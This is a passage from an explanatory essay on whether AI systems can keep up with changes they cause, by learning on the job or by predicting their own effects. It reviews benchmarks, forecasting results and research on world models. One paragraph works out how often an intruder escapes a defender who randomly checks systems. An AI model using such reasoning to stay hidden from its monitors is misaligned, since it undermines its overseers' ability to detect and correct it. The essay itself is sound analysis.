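| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Zhu and colleagues fit each model's average with the curve

score = *C*/(1 + (*m*/*t*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time spent, *C* is a ceiling, *m* is the time needed to reach half the ceiling, and *b* sets how steep the rise is. For Claude Opus 4.8, a ceiling of 54.5, an *m* of 0.8 hours and a *b* of 1 come close to the scores in the table. With those values, another 12 hours would add only about 1.6 points.

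The curves explain at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average, and curves fitted to only the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within a point. Close fits and predictions are easier to get here because a best score so far can never fall, and averaging 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the good fit is weak evidence of how the agents learn.

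Newer models improved faster. Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, and measured how much each model's score rose over two hours. That gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the overall trend was a doubling roughly every three months. Part of the increase may come from programming skill rather than learning, since a better programmer makes more progress from the same feedback.

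### Learning, or just more attempts?

An agent's best score also rises if it learns nothing and keeps trying until it gets lucky. To separate learning from luck, Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each with a total of 12 hours. In one, it worked continuously. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, with everything deleted in between, and kept its best result. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

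So repeated luck can't explain all of the improvement. But a restart deletes unfinished work as well as lessons. An agent that has written half a program in two hours can finish it in the next two, even if it has learned nothing about programming. A cleaner test would let some agents keep only their files and others only their notes.

Another experiment in the paper tested repeated restarts. Each fresh agent began with an empty context but had the old files and a written progress report. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with restarts and 42.6 in an ordinary continuous run. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1, respectively. Losing the context did no harm on average, although results on single tasks went up or down by more than 20 points. This is limited evidence that much of the benefit of a continuous run comes from the files and notes.

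A longer context still helped. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a million-token context than with a 200,000-token one. After 12 hours the lead had shrunk to 4.4 points, though it should have grown if the larger context mainly helped by preserving lessons from many hours earlier.

EdgeBench also lets agents fail repeatedly with little consequence. In one 12-hour run, a GPT-5.5 agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal submitted its work 224 times, and only 27 submissions noticeably raised its best score. The signal stayed the same throughout. A company or government under attack would not wait for an agent to make 224 attempts.

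### The dispute over learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel argues that models still don't improve with feedback as employees do. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes and answers his essay. Patel says that when he writes with a language model, its suggestions become good after he has rewritten several of its paragraphs, but by the end of the session it has lost this understanding of his style. He also complains that Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

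AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. Patel accepts that for common skills, such as using a browser, it is more efficient to teach the model once than to have every copy learn separately. But he says most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace, such as recognising a type of cell in slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. He expects human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

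Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think the weights themselves have to keep changing, and they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn this way. In the interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, published by Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk, but can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

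Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly change, and regularly add new random units. A paper by Dohare, Sutton and colleagues provides good evidence that adding new units preserves plasticity, but its main experiments don't test whether new units prevent forgetting. Javed also thinks that developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these methods, rather than add them to an existing one.

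Mowshowitz thinks existing tools could solve much of Patel's problem. Patel could give the model a collection of his past edits at the start of each session. A programmer could write the reason for an improvement into the code, where the model will see it before changing anything. Developers could also retrain the model from time to time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, thinks human learning is not fundamentally different from reinforcement learning on feedback. In his view, AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but are improving at both.

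Most of these replies are proposals, and Mowshowitz says he doesn't know whether the comments in the code would work yet. The two benchmarks provide better evidence. In EdgeBench, models with fixed weights improved for hours, so some learning on the job doesn't require continuous weight updates. Asawa and colleagues' results support Patel's complaint, since even the best system achieved only a quarter of its possible gain. Neither benchmark ran for weeks or compared the agents' improvement with a new employee's.

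### How often the weights change

Dohare and colleagues write that developers usually add a large amount of new data by discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together. This avoids both forgetting and loss of plasticity, but each run can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

Release dates show roughly how often customers receive new weights. OpenAI published its safety reports on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks apart, on March 5 and April 23, 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 on May 28. But a new release may contain little recent experience, and companies rarely disclose when they collected the training data or whether they started from an existing model.

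Some products update their models' weights more continuously. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits, does this, and Javed thinks Cursor's Composer model does too. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and then makes one update for everybody. A customer can't use this process to teach a private version of the model.

As of late 2026, there is no clear public case of a large laboratory's general assistant whose weights are continually updated from one customer's work. Sutton says in the 2026 interview that the weights of these laboratories' general assistants never change during use. This is weak evidence about what the companies do internally, because they could test such a system without announcing it.

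### One deployment or many copies

Patel expects future agents to specialise in different jobs and send their experience back to a central model, which would train on all of it at once. He credits the idea to Beren Millidge, a co-author of the study on Vietnamese. Cursor does something similar now and, as with the fleet of cars, pooling experience could make up for poor sample efficiency. If each copy of a system encounters a certain rare failure once a year, ten thousand copies encounter it about 27 times a day, producing more than 1,300 examples in the seven weeks between two releases.

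When a change affects only one company, such as a new refund policy, that company's own agent can record it within minutes. A merged model would learn of it weeks later, and training data from thousands of companies with other policies might outweigh it. Pooling also has diminishing returns. Patel doubts that the millionth copy of an AI consultant would encounter much that the others had not.

Copies of an AI system may have no separate experiences to pool when an event happens only once. A reader commenting on Patel's essay expects large groups of AI agents to learn many jobs faster than people do, but makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

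## Can a system predict its effects instead of learning from them?

When an event happens only once, a system can't learn about it from repeated attempts, but it may still be able to predict what its actions will do. For example, a fund that plans to double in size can expect its larger orders to move prices further and trade differently from the start, rather than learning this by losing money. Premise 3 of the fragility argument leaves out this possibility because it compares the speed of change only with the speed of learning.

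### What a forecast is worth

In the tracking model, a fund that can forecast a share *f* of the drift *v* in its effect on prices can add *f*·*v* to its estimate after each trade. It then has to learn only the remaining drift, (1 − *f*)·*v*, and only that part causes lag.

Foreseeing 90% of the drift reduces the error exactly as much as having ten times the experience, because the error depends only on the product of drift and noise variance. With a drift of 0.001 and a noise variance of 1, the typical error falls from 0.11 to 0.05. In general, foreseeing a share *f* of the drift reduces the error as much as having 1/(1 − *f*) times the experience, which is 2 times at 50% and 100 times at 99%.

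Prediction could make up for very slow learning. Suppose Patel's guess is right and a trained system needs a hundred times as much new experience as a person. The system would still track a change as well as the person if it predicted 99% of the drift and the person predicted none.

A forecast can also be useless or harmful. If it predicts twice the true drift, the estimate runs ahead of the target by as much as it would lag without a forecast. If it predicts the right amount of drift in the wrong direction, the squared error rises by 59%. Persistent errors like these do more damage than random ones. If a forecast is right on average but misses by 0.001 in a random direction at every step, each miss is as large as the drift itself. But the misses largely cancel out, so the squared error can still fall from 0.012 with no forecast to about 0.001.

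The changes a system causes should be easier to foresee than other changes in one respect, because the system can know its own plans. High-Flyer could have forecast its own growth far more easily than the debt crisis at Evergrande. But to predict the effects of that growth, it would also have needed to know how the market would respond.

### Escaping the retraining loop

Foresight makes a bigger difference when retraining diverges. The video platform has no correct prediction when *e* is 1.2, because viewing time can't be negative, but the same formula can describe how a published forecast affects a share price, which can fall as well as rise. Suppose a price would rise by 1% if nobody forecast anything, and each percentage point in an analyst's forecast moves it by another *e* points as people trade on it. A forecast of *θ* percent then leads to a change of 1 + *e*·*θ* percent.

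If *e* is 1.2, copying the latest result into the next forecast fails as it did for the platform. But an analyst who knows *e* can solve *θ* = 1 + 1.2·*θ* and immediately publish a forecast of −5%. People sell, the price falls by 5%, and the forecast is correct.

If there is no noise, the analyst can work out *e* from two forecasts and their results, as the platform could. The table shows what happens if the analyst has the wrong value of *e*.

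| Analyst's belief about *e* | Forecast | Actual change | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effect) | 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 1.1 | −10 | −11 | 1 |
| 1.2 (correct) | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 1.3 | −3.3 | −3 | 0.3 |

A fairly good model of one's own influence can be worse than no model. The analyst who believes that *e* is 0.9 is much closer to the truth than the one who ignores the effect, but misses by more than twice as much. The miss equals the error in the belief divided by the distance between the belief and 1, so the same error produces a much larger miss when the belief is near 1.

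Still, the analyst who wrongly published −10 can recover quickly. A result of −11 is possible only if *e* is 1.2, so the next forecast can be exactly right. Even an analyst who starts at −5 has to keep allowing for the effect, because any small disturbance would grow if the analyst went back to copying.

Noise makes *e* harder to estimate. If each result has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, forecasts of 0 and 1 give an estimate of *e* with a standard error of about 0.14, which is too large here. Forecasts of 0 and 10 would reduce the error to 0.014, but a forecast of 10 would mislead people badly.

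In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model a setting where a share *α* of the data changes independently of the learner and the rest reacts to it. If a fifth of the market ignores the analyst, the overall reaction falls from 1.2 to 0.96, so retraining settles again. But its guaranteed accuracy is poor, because the bound on total extra loss grows with how far the stable point moves, and at 0.96 the bound multiplies that movement by 25.

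Lee and Zrnic also analyse learners that deploy slightly different models to see how the reaction changes. These learners can track the best model, which may be better than the stable one, but they need more data. Ignoring constants, the bound on their total extra loss is about 1,000 with ten parameters and 10,000 periods, even if nothing drifts. Without drift, the bound for retraining doesn't grow with time. The result also requires the loss to be convex once it includes the world's reaction. Lee and Zrnic note that a stronger reaction can break this condition, so it may be hardest for learners to optimise for their own effects when those effects are large.

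### Estimating how the world reacts

The analyst succeeded because the form of the reaction was known, which left only one number to find. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) examines what happens when a learner assumes the wrong form. In the paper's method, the learner deploys various models and records the data that follow each one. It then fits a simple formula for the reaction and calculates, without further data, which model would do best if the formula were true.

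One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.2·*θ* + 0.05·*θ*², where *θ* is the forecast, but the learner assumes a straight line, 0.5 + *β*·*θ*. With plenty of data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fit is *β* = 0.2375, and the learner picks a forecast of 72.6%. The best forecast is 74.3%, and ordinary retraining would settle at 65.2%. Although the learner's formula is wrong, its forecast adds about a thirtieth as much loss, relative to the best forecast, as retraining's does.

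Lin and Zrnic prove that the extra loss is at most twice the sum of two errors. The first comes from assuming the wrong form for the reaction, and more data doesn't reduce it. The second comes from limited data and shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* for *n* samples. A method that assumes almost nothing about the reaction avoids the first error, but for a model with five parameters its error can shrink as slowly as *n*^(−1/6). Ignoring constants, reducing the error from limited data to 0.1 takes 100 samples at the faster rate and a million at the slower one.

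Lin and Zrnic's simulations fit this pattern. In one, people changed their features to get a better score, and the learner used a wrong estimate of how quickly larger changes become harder to make. It quickly settled on a model, but that model's loss stayed somewhat higher than the best achievable. A method that made no assumptions about how people react improved slowly. They acknowledge that their method may be of little use to a learner with very little information about how people will react.

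The variety of deployed models also matters. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that data from a single model lack coverage, because each kind of person has received only one kind of prediction. If a school has always predicted that students with poor grades will drop out, and has always helped them, its records can't show how those students would have done after a more hopeful prediction.

A system can also predict the final reaction correctly but act on that prediction too early. Suppose viewers of the video platform with *e* = 0.5 close a fifth of the distance to their new habits each day. The correct final prediction is 2 minutes, but if the platform makes it on the first day, when people have been watching for 1 minute, they watch for only 1.2 minutes. A platform that also accounted for how quickly viewers adjust would correctly predict 1.11 minutes. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe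 a method by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj for planning such intermediate steps.

### Acting in order to learn

Engineers have studied the choice between using a model and improving it since about 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum named the problem dual control. A controller has to regulate a system and learn how it works, and these aims can conflict.

Suppose an operator wants to lower the water in a tank by one unit. Turning a valve by *u* changes the level by *u*, but the operator doesn't know in which direction, and both are equally likely. The goal is to minimize the squared distance from the right level, added up each minute. The valve's average effect is zero, so an operator who acts only on that average leaves it alone and adds 1 to the total every minute. Turning the valve by 0.1 raises the expected squared distance in the first minute to 1.01, but it reveals the direction, and the operator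 can then correct the level. Over ten minutes, the expected total is 1.01 instead of 10.

Noise would increase the number of tests needed. If the measured change has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the operator needs about 400 tests of a tenth of a turn to be fairly sure of the direction, but only about four tests of a full turn.

According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), ordinary adaptive control uses only past observations, while dual control also accounts for what future observations will reveal. Finding the best plan is often impractical because the controller has to account for every possible observation and how each would change its later choices.

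Experiments are especially important for induced change. Rantzer points out in *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) that a controller can learn how a system moves by itself just by watching, but must use its own input to learn that input's effect. He derives an exact solution for linear systems with one input, where an adversary picks the disturbances and the unknown parameters. Once the controller has enough data, it stops experimenting and treats its best estimate as the truth. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a similar result for linear systems with quadratic costs, where acting on the best estimate is nearly optimal if the uncertainty is already small enough for the controller to keep the system stable.

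A few well-chosen tests can replace a long period of trial and error. But a test also has effects, and if people react to what the system does, a small test may warn them about the larger action.

### Does coping with change require a causal model?

A single number like *e* describes one reaction. A causal model records which variables affect which others and how strongly, so a system can use it to calculate the result of a change it has never seen. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes must have learned such a model.

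The agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule, such as forcing a switch on or adding two degrees to every temperature. Random mixtures of these also count. The agent knows which change has happened but can't retrain. If it always makes the best decision, its decisions alone are enough to work out the causal structure and all the probabilities for everything that affects its payoff. If it does slightly worse, its decisions give an approximate model, which has errors in proportion to the shortfall and may miss some weak causes.

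An example adapted from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) shows why. An inspector has to guess whether a machine is sound and earns a point for being right. In cold weather the machine is sound 70% of the time, but the researchers don't know this. They tell the inspector that it is cold, that the machine is running normally with probability *q*, and that otherwise somebody has broken it. "Sound" is the better guess only if 0.7·*q* is more than one half. As the researchers lower *q*, the inspector switches to "broken" at 5/7, which lets them calculate the 70%. They then repeat the test for hot weather. If the calculated percentage differs, the weather affects the machine. An inspector who always switches at the right point must already have this information in some form.

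Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out nearly optimal decisions after any such change if it knows what the change was.

The theorem assumes that each variable has a finite number of possible values, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable. It holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes only finely balanced exceptions. It also assumes that the agent's decision can't affect its payoff by changing the environment, which is the most important assumption for the fragility argument. A weather forecaster satisfies this condition, but High-Flyer doesn't, because its orders moved the prices it paid. The theorem therefore doesn't cover induced change, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such cases.

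*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the proof to agents whose actions affect their environment. A shorter paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, the source of the inspector example, gives an algorithm for recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions. The algorithm assumes a perfect agent that makes a single decision, and it requires knowing in advance which variables that decision directly affects. Even then, it recovers no probabilities for those variables. For a fund, these would include how an order changes the price.

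*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves another theorem, which deals directly with the results of actions. If an agent can pursue many goals made up of several steps, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each result. Suppose an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 51 steps. If a result follows an action half the time, the agent's choices reveal that probability to within about 11 percentage points. With goals of up to 201 steps, they reveal it to within about 5 points. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of these probabilities.

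This theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the results of actions never change. The second assumption excludes permanent damage, and the third excludes drift. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses worlds that the agent sees only partly.

These results show that a system can't handle a wide range of new situations at the first attempt without a good causal model, though they don't show that any particular AI system has one. The system must learn the relevant causes either before the change, perhaps from history or other people's experiments, or after it. Richens and colleagues conclude that a system that can't learn an adequate model in advance will need to do some learning during use, limited by how fast it can interact with the world. Premise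 3 still applies in those cases.

### Rivals that are also learning

A system can also try to predict how other learners will change their behaviour in response to it. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total amount they make. If each firm keeps choosing the most profitable amount given what the other made last time, both end up making 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

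Now suppose one firm foresees how the other will adjust. It makes 6 and keeps to that amount. The other firm's best response is to make 3, so the price is 3, and the first firm earns 18 while its rival earns 9. The first firm does better by choosing an amount that leads its rival to respond in a way that benefits it.

Researchers call a version of this opponent shaping, in which a learner accounts for how its behaviour will affect another learner's next update. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adds this effect to the learner's update rule. When two such learners played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they often arrived at tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates as long as the other does. Ordinary learners mostly ended up betraying each other.

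The method depends on correctly predicting how the rival learns. If both firms expect the other to cut output, both make 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Each has correctly predicted how a simple learner would respond, but its rival reasons the same way it does.

### When prediction fails

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Suppose the forecast and the result must both lie between 0 and 10, and a small change in the forecast changes the result only slightly. The result can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 10. Since the result never jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 10, the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

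This proves that a correct forecast exists, but finding it still requires knowing how people would react. If the reaction jumps, there may be no correct forecast, as in the earlier example where the outcome jumps at ½. A forecaster could avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret, but an AI system that acts on its forecasts may reveal them through its actions.

People's reactions also depend on what they expect the system to do. In a 1976 criticism of economic models, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data can disappear when a government bases a new policy on it, because people adjust their decisions to the policy. The analyst could have the same problem. Suppose that *e* is 0.5 while few people follow the forecasts, so the analyst correctly publishes 2. As the forecasts become famous, more people trade on them and *e* rises to 0.8. A forecast of 2 now leads to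 a rise of 2.6. The analyst could predict this change only with a model of why people follow forecasts. Models of people's goals may stay accurate longer than patterns in their past behaviour, but they can also be wrong.

Opponents can choose to be unpredictable. If a defender checks one of ten systems at random after each of an intruder's actions, an intruder who works in one system at a time and knows this policy perfectly still has a 10% chance of being discovered each time, and about a 12% chance of staying hidden through 20 actions. A better model of the defender wouldn't improve these odds, because the intruder can't predict the random choice.

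In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly even when nobody is trying to be unpredictable. If an error doubles every day, a measurement that is off by 0.001 leads to a forecast that is off by about 1 after ten days. A measurement a thousand times as accurate extends the useful forecast by only ten more days. Measuring again each day is a much easier way to keep the error small, provided the AI system can still correct its course.

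Predictions of an action's effects are also weak when the action has no precedent, as when a fund that has made only small trades plans a large one. Suppose the reaction to a forecast *θ* could be either 1 + 0.5·*θ* or 1 + 0.5·*θ* + 0.1·*θ*². For forecasts up to 0.5, the two formulas differ by at most 0.025, which ordinary noise could easily hide. At a forecast of 5, they differ by 2.5.

### When anticipation is enough

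Prediction can replace learning afterwards if the system already knows what its action will do, or can find out in a test that resembles the real case. Much software work comes close to this. When AI agents translated Bun into Rust, they could compile and run the new code and fix their mistakes before release.

When a system deals with people, it can usually predict only some of its effects and has to learn the rest. A fund can predict that larger orders will move prices, but it still has to learn by how much, and how other funds will respond once they notice. Suppose it predicts 90% of the drift and its rivals predict none, but it needs a hundred times as much experience as they do to learn the same amount. It would then track the market as badly as a fund that predicts none of the drift and needs ten times as much experience as the rivals. Even if the fund could predict all of its own effects,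 it would still have to learn the drift that other people cause.

Premise 3 should therefore compare the speed of learning with the speed of unforeseen change. A slow learner can stay competent while it changes its surroundings, as long as it expected most of the changes. It is most likely to fail where its actions provoke reactions it could not have tested beforehand.

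## How well do current systems predict the results of their own actions?

Foresight is easiest to measure in video games, because the rules stay fixed and researchers can compare every prediction with what happens next. It is much harder to test whether a system can predict how people will react to it, and there is far less evidence.

### Practising inside a learned game

In the video game Minecraft, players have to make a series of tools before they can mine a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained to mine diamonds without any live play during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings that included the players' actions.

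A network first learned to predict the next video frames from the earlier frames and the player's actions, which made it a world model. It then learned to imitate useful parts of the recordings and to predict rewards. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model. It chose actions, the network generated the frames that would follow, and reinforcement learning made the more successful choices more likely.

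In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7% of games. An agent that was built on Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

The earlier agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learned to find diamonds from live play within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at 20 steps a second, the frame rate of Dreamer 4's recordings. Dreamer 4 needed no live play for training, but it didn't need less experience, since its recordings contain about 183 million frames. It did avoid the risk of letting a half-trained agent act, which matters more for a robot than for a game.

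A person tested Dreamer 4's world model by trying to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, Dreamer 4's predictions use only the previous 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

The Minecraft world model needed action records for only a small part of its training video. With records for just 100 of the 2,541 hours, it gained 85% of the accuracy that the full records would have added by one measure, and all of it by another. In a second test, the model received action records only for the game's ordinary landscape. It still achieved 76% to 80% of the possible accuracy gain in two strange-looking regions that it had seen only in videos without actions. A system can therefore learn much of what its actions will do by watching others, if it also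 has a small sample that connects actions to results. However, Minecraft's rules stay the same as a player improves, so these tests don't show how well a system would predict its actions' results in a world that changes in response to it.

### Writing the rules as a program

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a system that builds its world model while it plays the ARC-AGI-3 games, since nobody has thousands of hours of recordings of an unfamiliar game. A language model writes a Python program that sets up a level, calculates what each action does, draws the resulting grid and determines whether the level is won, lost or still going. Tycho runs the program on past moves and compares its grids with the real ones. If they match, the language model can use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves without using up real ones.

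In one game, the player moves coloured pieces past barriers using pistons. The program at first had every piston extending downward, and a search of all 6,888 reachable positions found no solution. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then guessed that pistons extend away from the surface that holds them. The first move of its new plan also tested this guess, and the piston behaved as predicted. The model finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

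Lehmann and colleagues compared four arrangements on the 25 public games, all with Claude Opus 4.8. In the table, a predicted grid counts as correct only if every cell the program fills in is right.

| Who writes the program | Score | Levels completed, of 183 | Correct predictions of the next grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1 | 157 | – |
| The model that plays | 85.4 | 162 | 13.9% |
| A helper, when the player asks | 88.5 | 166 | 16.2% |
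| A helper, automatically after errors | 83.1 | 162 | 88.1% |

The player that could ask a helper used 19% fewer actions than the player without a program on the 157 levels both completed. The most accurate programs did not produce the best play. Each arrangement was run only once, and the differences among the three that wrote programs could easily depend on the choice of games, so their ranking is uncertain.

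An accurate program can still fail. In one game, the helper worked out how a gripper moves blocks but never discovered the goal. It kept guessing goals and finding long plans to reach them, and the player spent 314 actions without completing a level.

The programs were also bad at predicting fatal moves. In all 22 cases where a program was running before a move that ended the game, it failed to predict the loss. Players often learn that a move is fatal only by making it, which is harmless in a game with restarts but not when an action can't be undone.

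Stronger models did better. With Tycho, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels and used 61% fewer actions than the human baselines, although the researchers had used five of the public games to develop the system.

### Simulating before acting

Agents that use computers could also benefit from predicting the results of their actions. *R-WoM* (2025) notes that many of these actions are irreversible or hard to undo, and has a model simulate several steps ahead for each action the agent is considering.

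An agent with a good simulator may not use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment, where they could try any action before taking it for real. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a house and moving objects with a robot arm. GPT-5 used the copy in about a fifth of tasks, and its average success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its average fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring models to simulate before every action lowered success further.

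Models often tested only the action they already favoured, or kept replanning without making progress. Models that ran simulations more often had less success, but difficult tasks probably lead to more simulation, so this doesn't prove that the extra simulation caused the worse results.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at using a simulator. In Tycho, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 634 of 644 recommendations from its program-writing helper and completed every level. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) also found that foresight was associated with higher success on some types of task.

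Side effects are a harder test, because an action can do what the agent intended and still cause damage later. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reorganises a database and causes harm that appears one or two steps later. The paper argues that language-model agents mostly lack a model of such indirect effects. It also examines a causal model that learned no causal links, a failure the test missed because it checked only that setting a variable to a value in the model gave it that value.

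### Predicting their own success

An agent that can't foresee every effect of its actions might still predict when it is likely to fail. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another copy read it and estimated the chance that it would work.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
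|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Lowering every estimate would correct the averages, but the estimates also did little to separate good code from bad. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.2 Codex rated the success higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its estimates from before any code existed did slightly better, at 62%, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. Confidence usually fell while the agents worked, but by about the same amount whether or not they succeeded.

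*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate, although it still helped rank cases.

Training can improve a model's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to give its chance of eventual success, *c*, with every action. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success. In a game of household tasks, the average gap between estimated and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12.

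Most of this improvement came from recognising difficult tasks at the first step. The model was worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail. That is closer to predicting the results of its own actions, because only the actions differ between attempts. In a separate test on recorded attempts, a formula based only on the number of steps and the length of the model's output predicted success at least as well as the trained estimates in two of three environments.

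Newer models also misjudge how long they will take, but they overestimate the time. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave a median forecast of 15 minutes across 222 tasks. Their actual median times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively.

### Forecasting the world

AI systems are much better at forecasting public events. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that people were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On September 5, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

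*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, cautions that recent tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. He thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. For example, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for another.

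There are also claims of large profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. These stories are weak evidence of general skill, because people who lose money are less likely to talk about it.

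These successes don't show that AI systems can foresee reactions to what they do. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes ordinary forecasting from predicting what follows from a given action. The second is harder for several reasons.

A company can test a forecasting system on past events by giving it only the information available at the time. Those events would have happened whatever the system predicted, so the record contains the right answers. For an action, the record shows only what followed the choice somebody made, not what the alternatives would have caused. A forecaster can also learn a lot about a public event from news and betting odds, but nobody publishes odds on an agent's private plan.

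Correlations in past data can mislead too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of an election and the economy. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the opposition wins 80% of elections held in a weak economy and 20% of those held in a strong one. Suppose the economy then stays as it was 90% of the time, whoever wins. A weak economy follows 74% of opposition victories and 26% of defeats, even though the election has no effect on the economy. A system that used these figures to decide whom to support would wrongly treat an opposition victory as bad for the economy.

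About a year before that essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Its experts think the systems have improved but are still behind the best human forecasters. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see the effect. This would test causal forecasts directly, but it wouldn't show how well a system predicts people who are also trying to predict it. The simulated vending businesses described earlier don't show this either, because they measure the business's performance, not whether the agent foresaw anyone's response.

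AI forecasts may already be changing what they predict. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the co-founder of Mantic, another forecasting company, says the forecasts probably have a small effect on markets because some customers trade on them. A $35 bet is too small to move the odds much, but someone betting millions would move them and have the same problem as High-Flyer.

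Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, perhaps because they usually start from how often similar things happened in the past. That method should also work badly for an AI system predicting the results of actions that have no precedent.

### Does planning further ahead help?

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence gives less of an advantage the further ahead a plan reaches. The world is chaotic, so small unknowns eventually make even an excellent forecast wrong. As support, they pointed out that chief executives don't have the highest measured intelligence. AI systems should therefore have their greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and people who use AI for those tasks could compete with an AI system that makes long-term plans.

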